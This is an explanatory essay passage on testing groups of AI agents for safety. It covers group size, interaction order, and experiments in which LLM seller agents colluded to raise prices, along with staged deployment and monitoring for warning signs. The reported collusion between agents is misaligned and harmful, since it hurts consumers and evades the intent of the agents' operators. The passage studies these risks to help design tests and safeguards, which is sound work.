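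Companies would also have to cooperate to test agents that will interact in the same market. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that commercial secrecy can hinder this cooperation, and that current testing frameworks are only beginning to cover groups of agents.

Deployments are growing quickly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's earlier proof, published in September 2026, had used dozens of agents. A group-size test run that summer would have covered a small fraction of the number of agents used in the autumn.

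Other researchers think that agents' objectives, capabilities and communication matter more than their number. According to Hammond and colleagues, Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting agents' communication channels, objectives, training data and designs. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested whether safety schemes that rely on preventing collusion this way would work.

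*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) emphasizes how agents are connected. In a chain of agents built on a small Llama model, changing only the order in which they acted changed the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. A full-size test of a single order could therefore miss a failure that a small test of several orders would catch.

Large populations can also have little effect. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with millions of members. Despite their activity, the agents did not converge on shared ideas or form a lasting social structure. This is evidence that numbers alone don't create a society, but it doesn't rule out size effects among agents with a common task or a reason to cooperate.

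The collusion experiments partly support both sides. Pairing a patient seller with one that cared only about immediate profit cut the price rise from 22% to 10%, and hiding one seller's price data from the other cut it to 7%. Going from two sellers to five cut it to 3%, so the number of agents mattered at least as much as either change. Instructions had the largest effect. Two patient sellers using GPT-5 mini charged 57% above the competitive level, but when the researchers told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29% below it. That comparison used only five runs per condition. A company that profits from collusion also has little reason to add the instruction.

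Incentives, information and communication are cheaper to vary than group size, so it makes sense to test them first, in small groups. Group size still has to be tested separately, because a safeguard's effect may change as the group grows. Full-size tests, like small ones, also need many runs to rule out rare failures. Ten runs with 1,000 agents and no failures are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, which few developers could afford.

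A less demanding option is to enlarge the deployment in steps and monitor continuous warning signs at each step, such as prices or the number of messages between agents that should be working alone. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that developers of single models update their forecasts as real use accumulates. This works for strategies that become gradually more common as the deployment grows. A strategy that appears abruptly above a hard limit gives no warning until a step crosses that limit, so each step has to be small enough for the developer to reverse.
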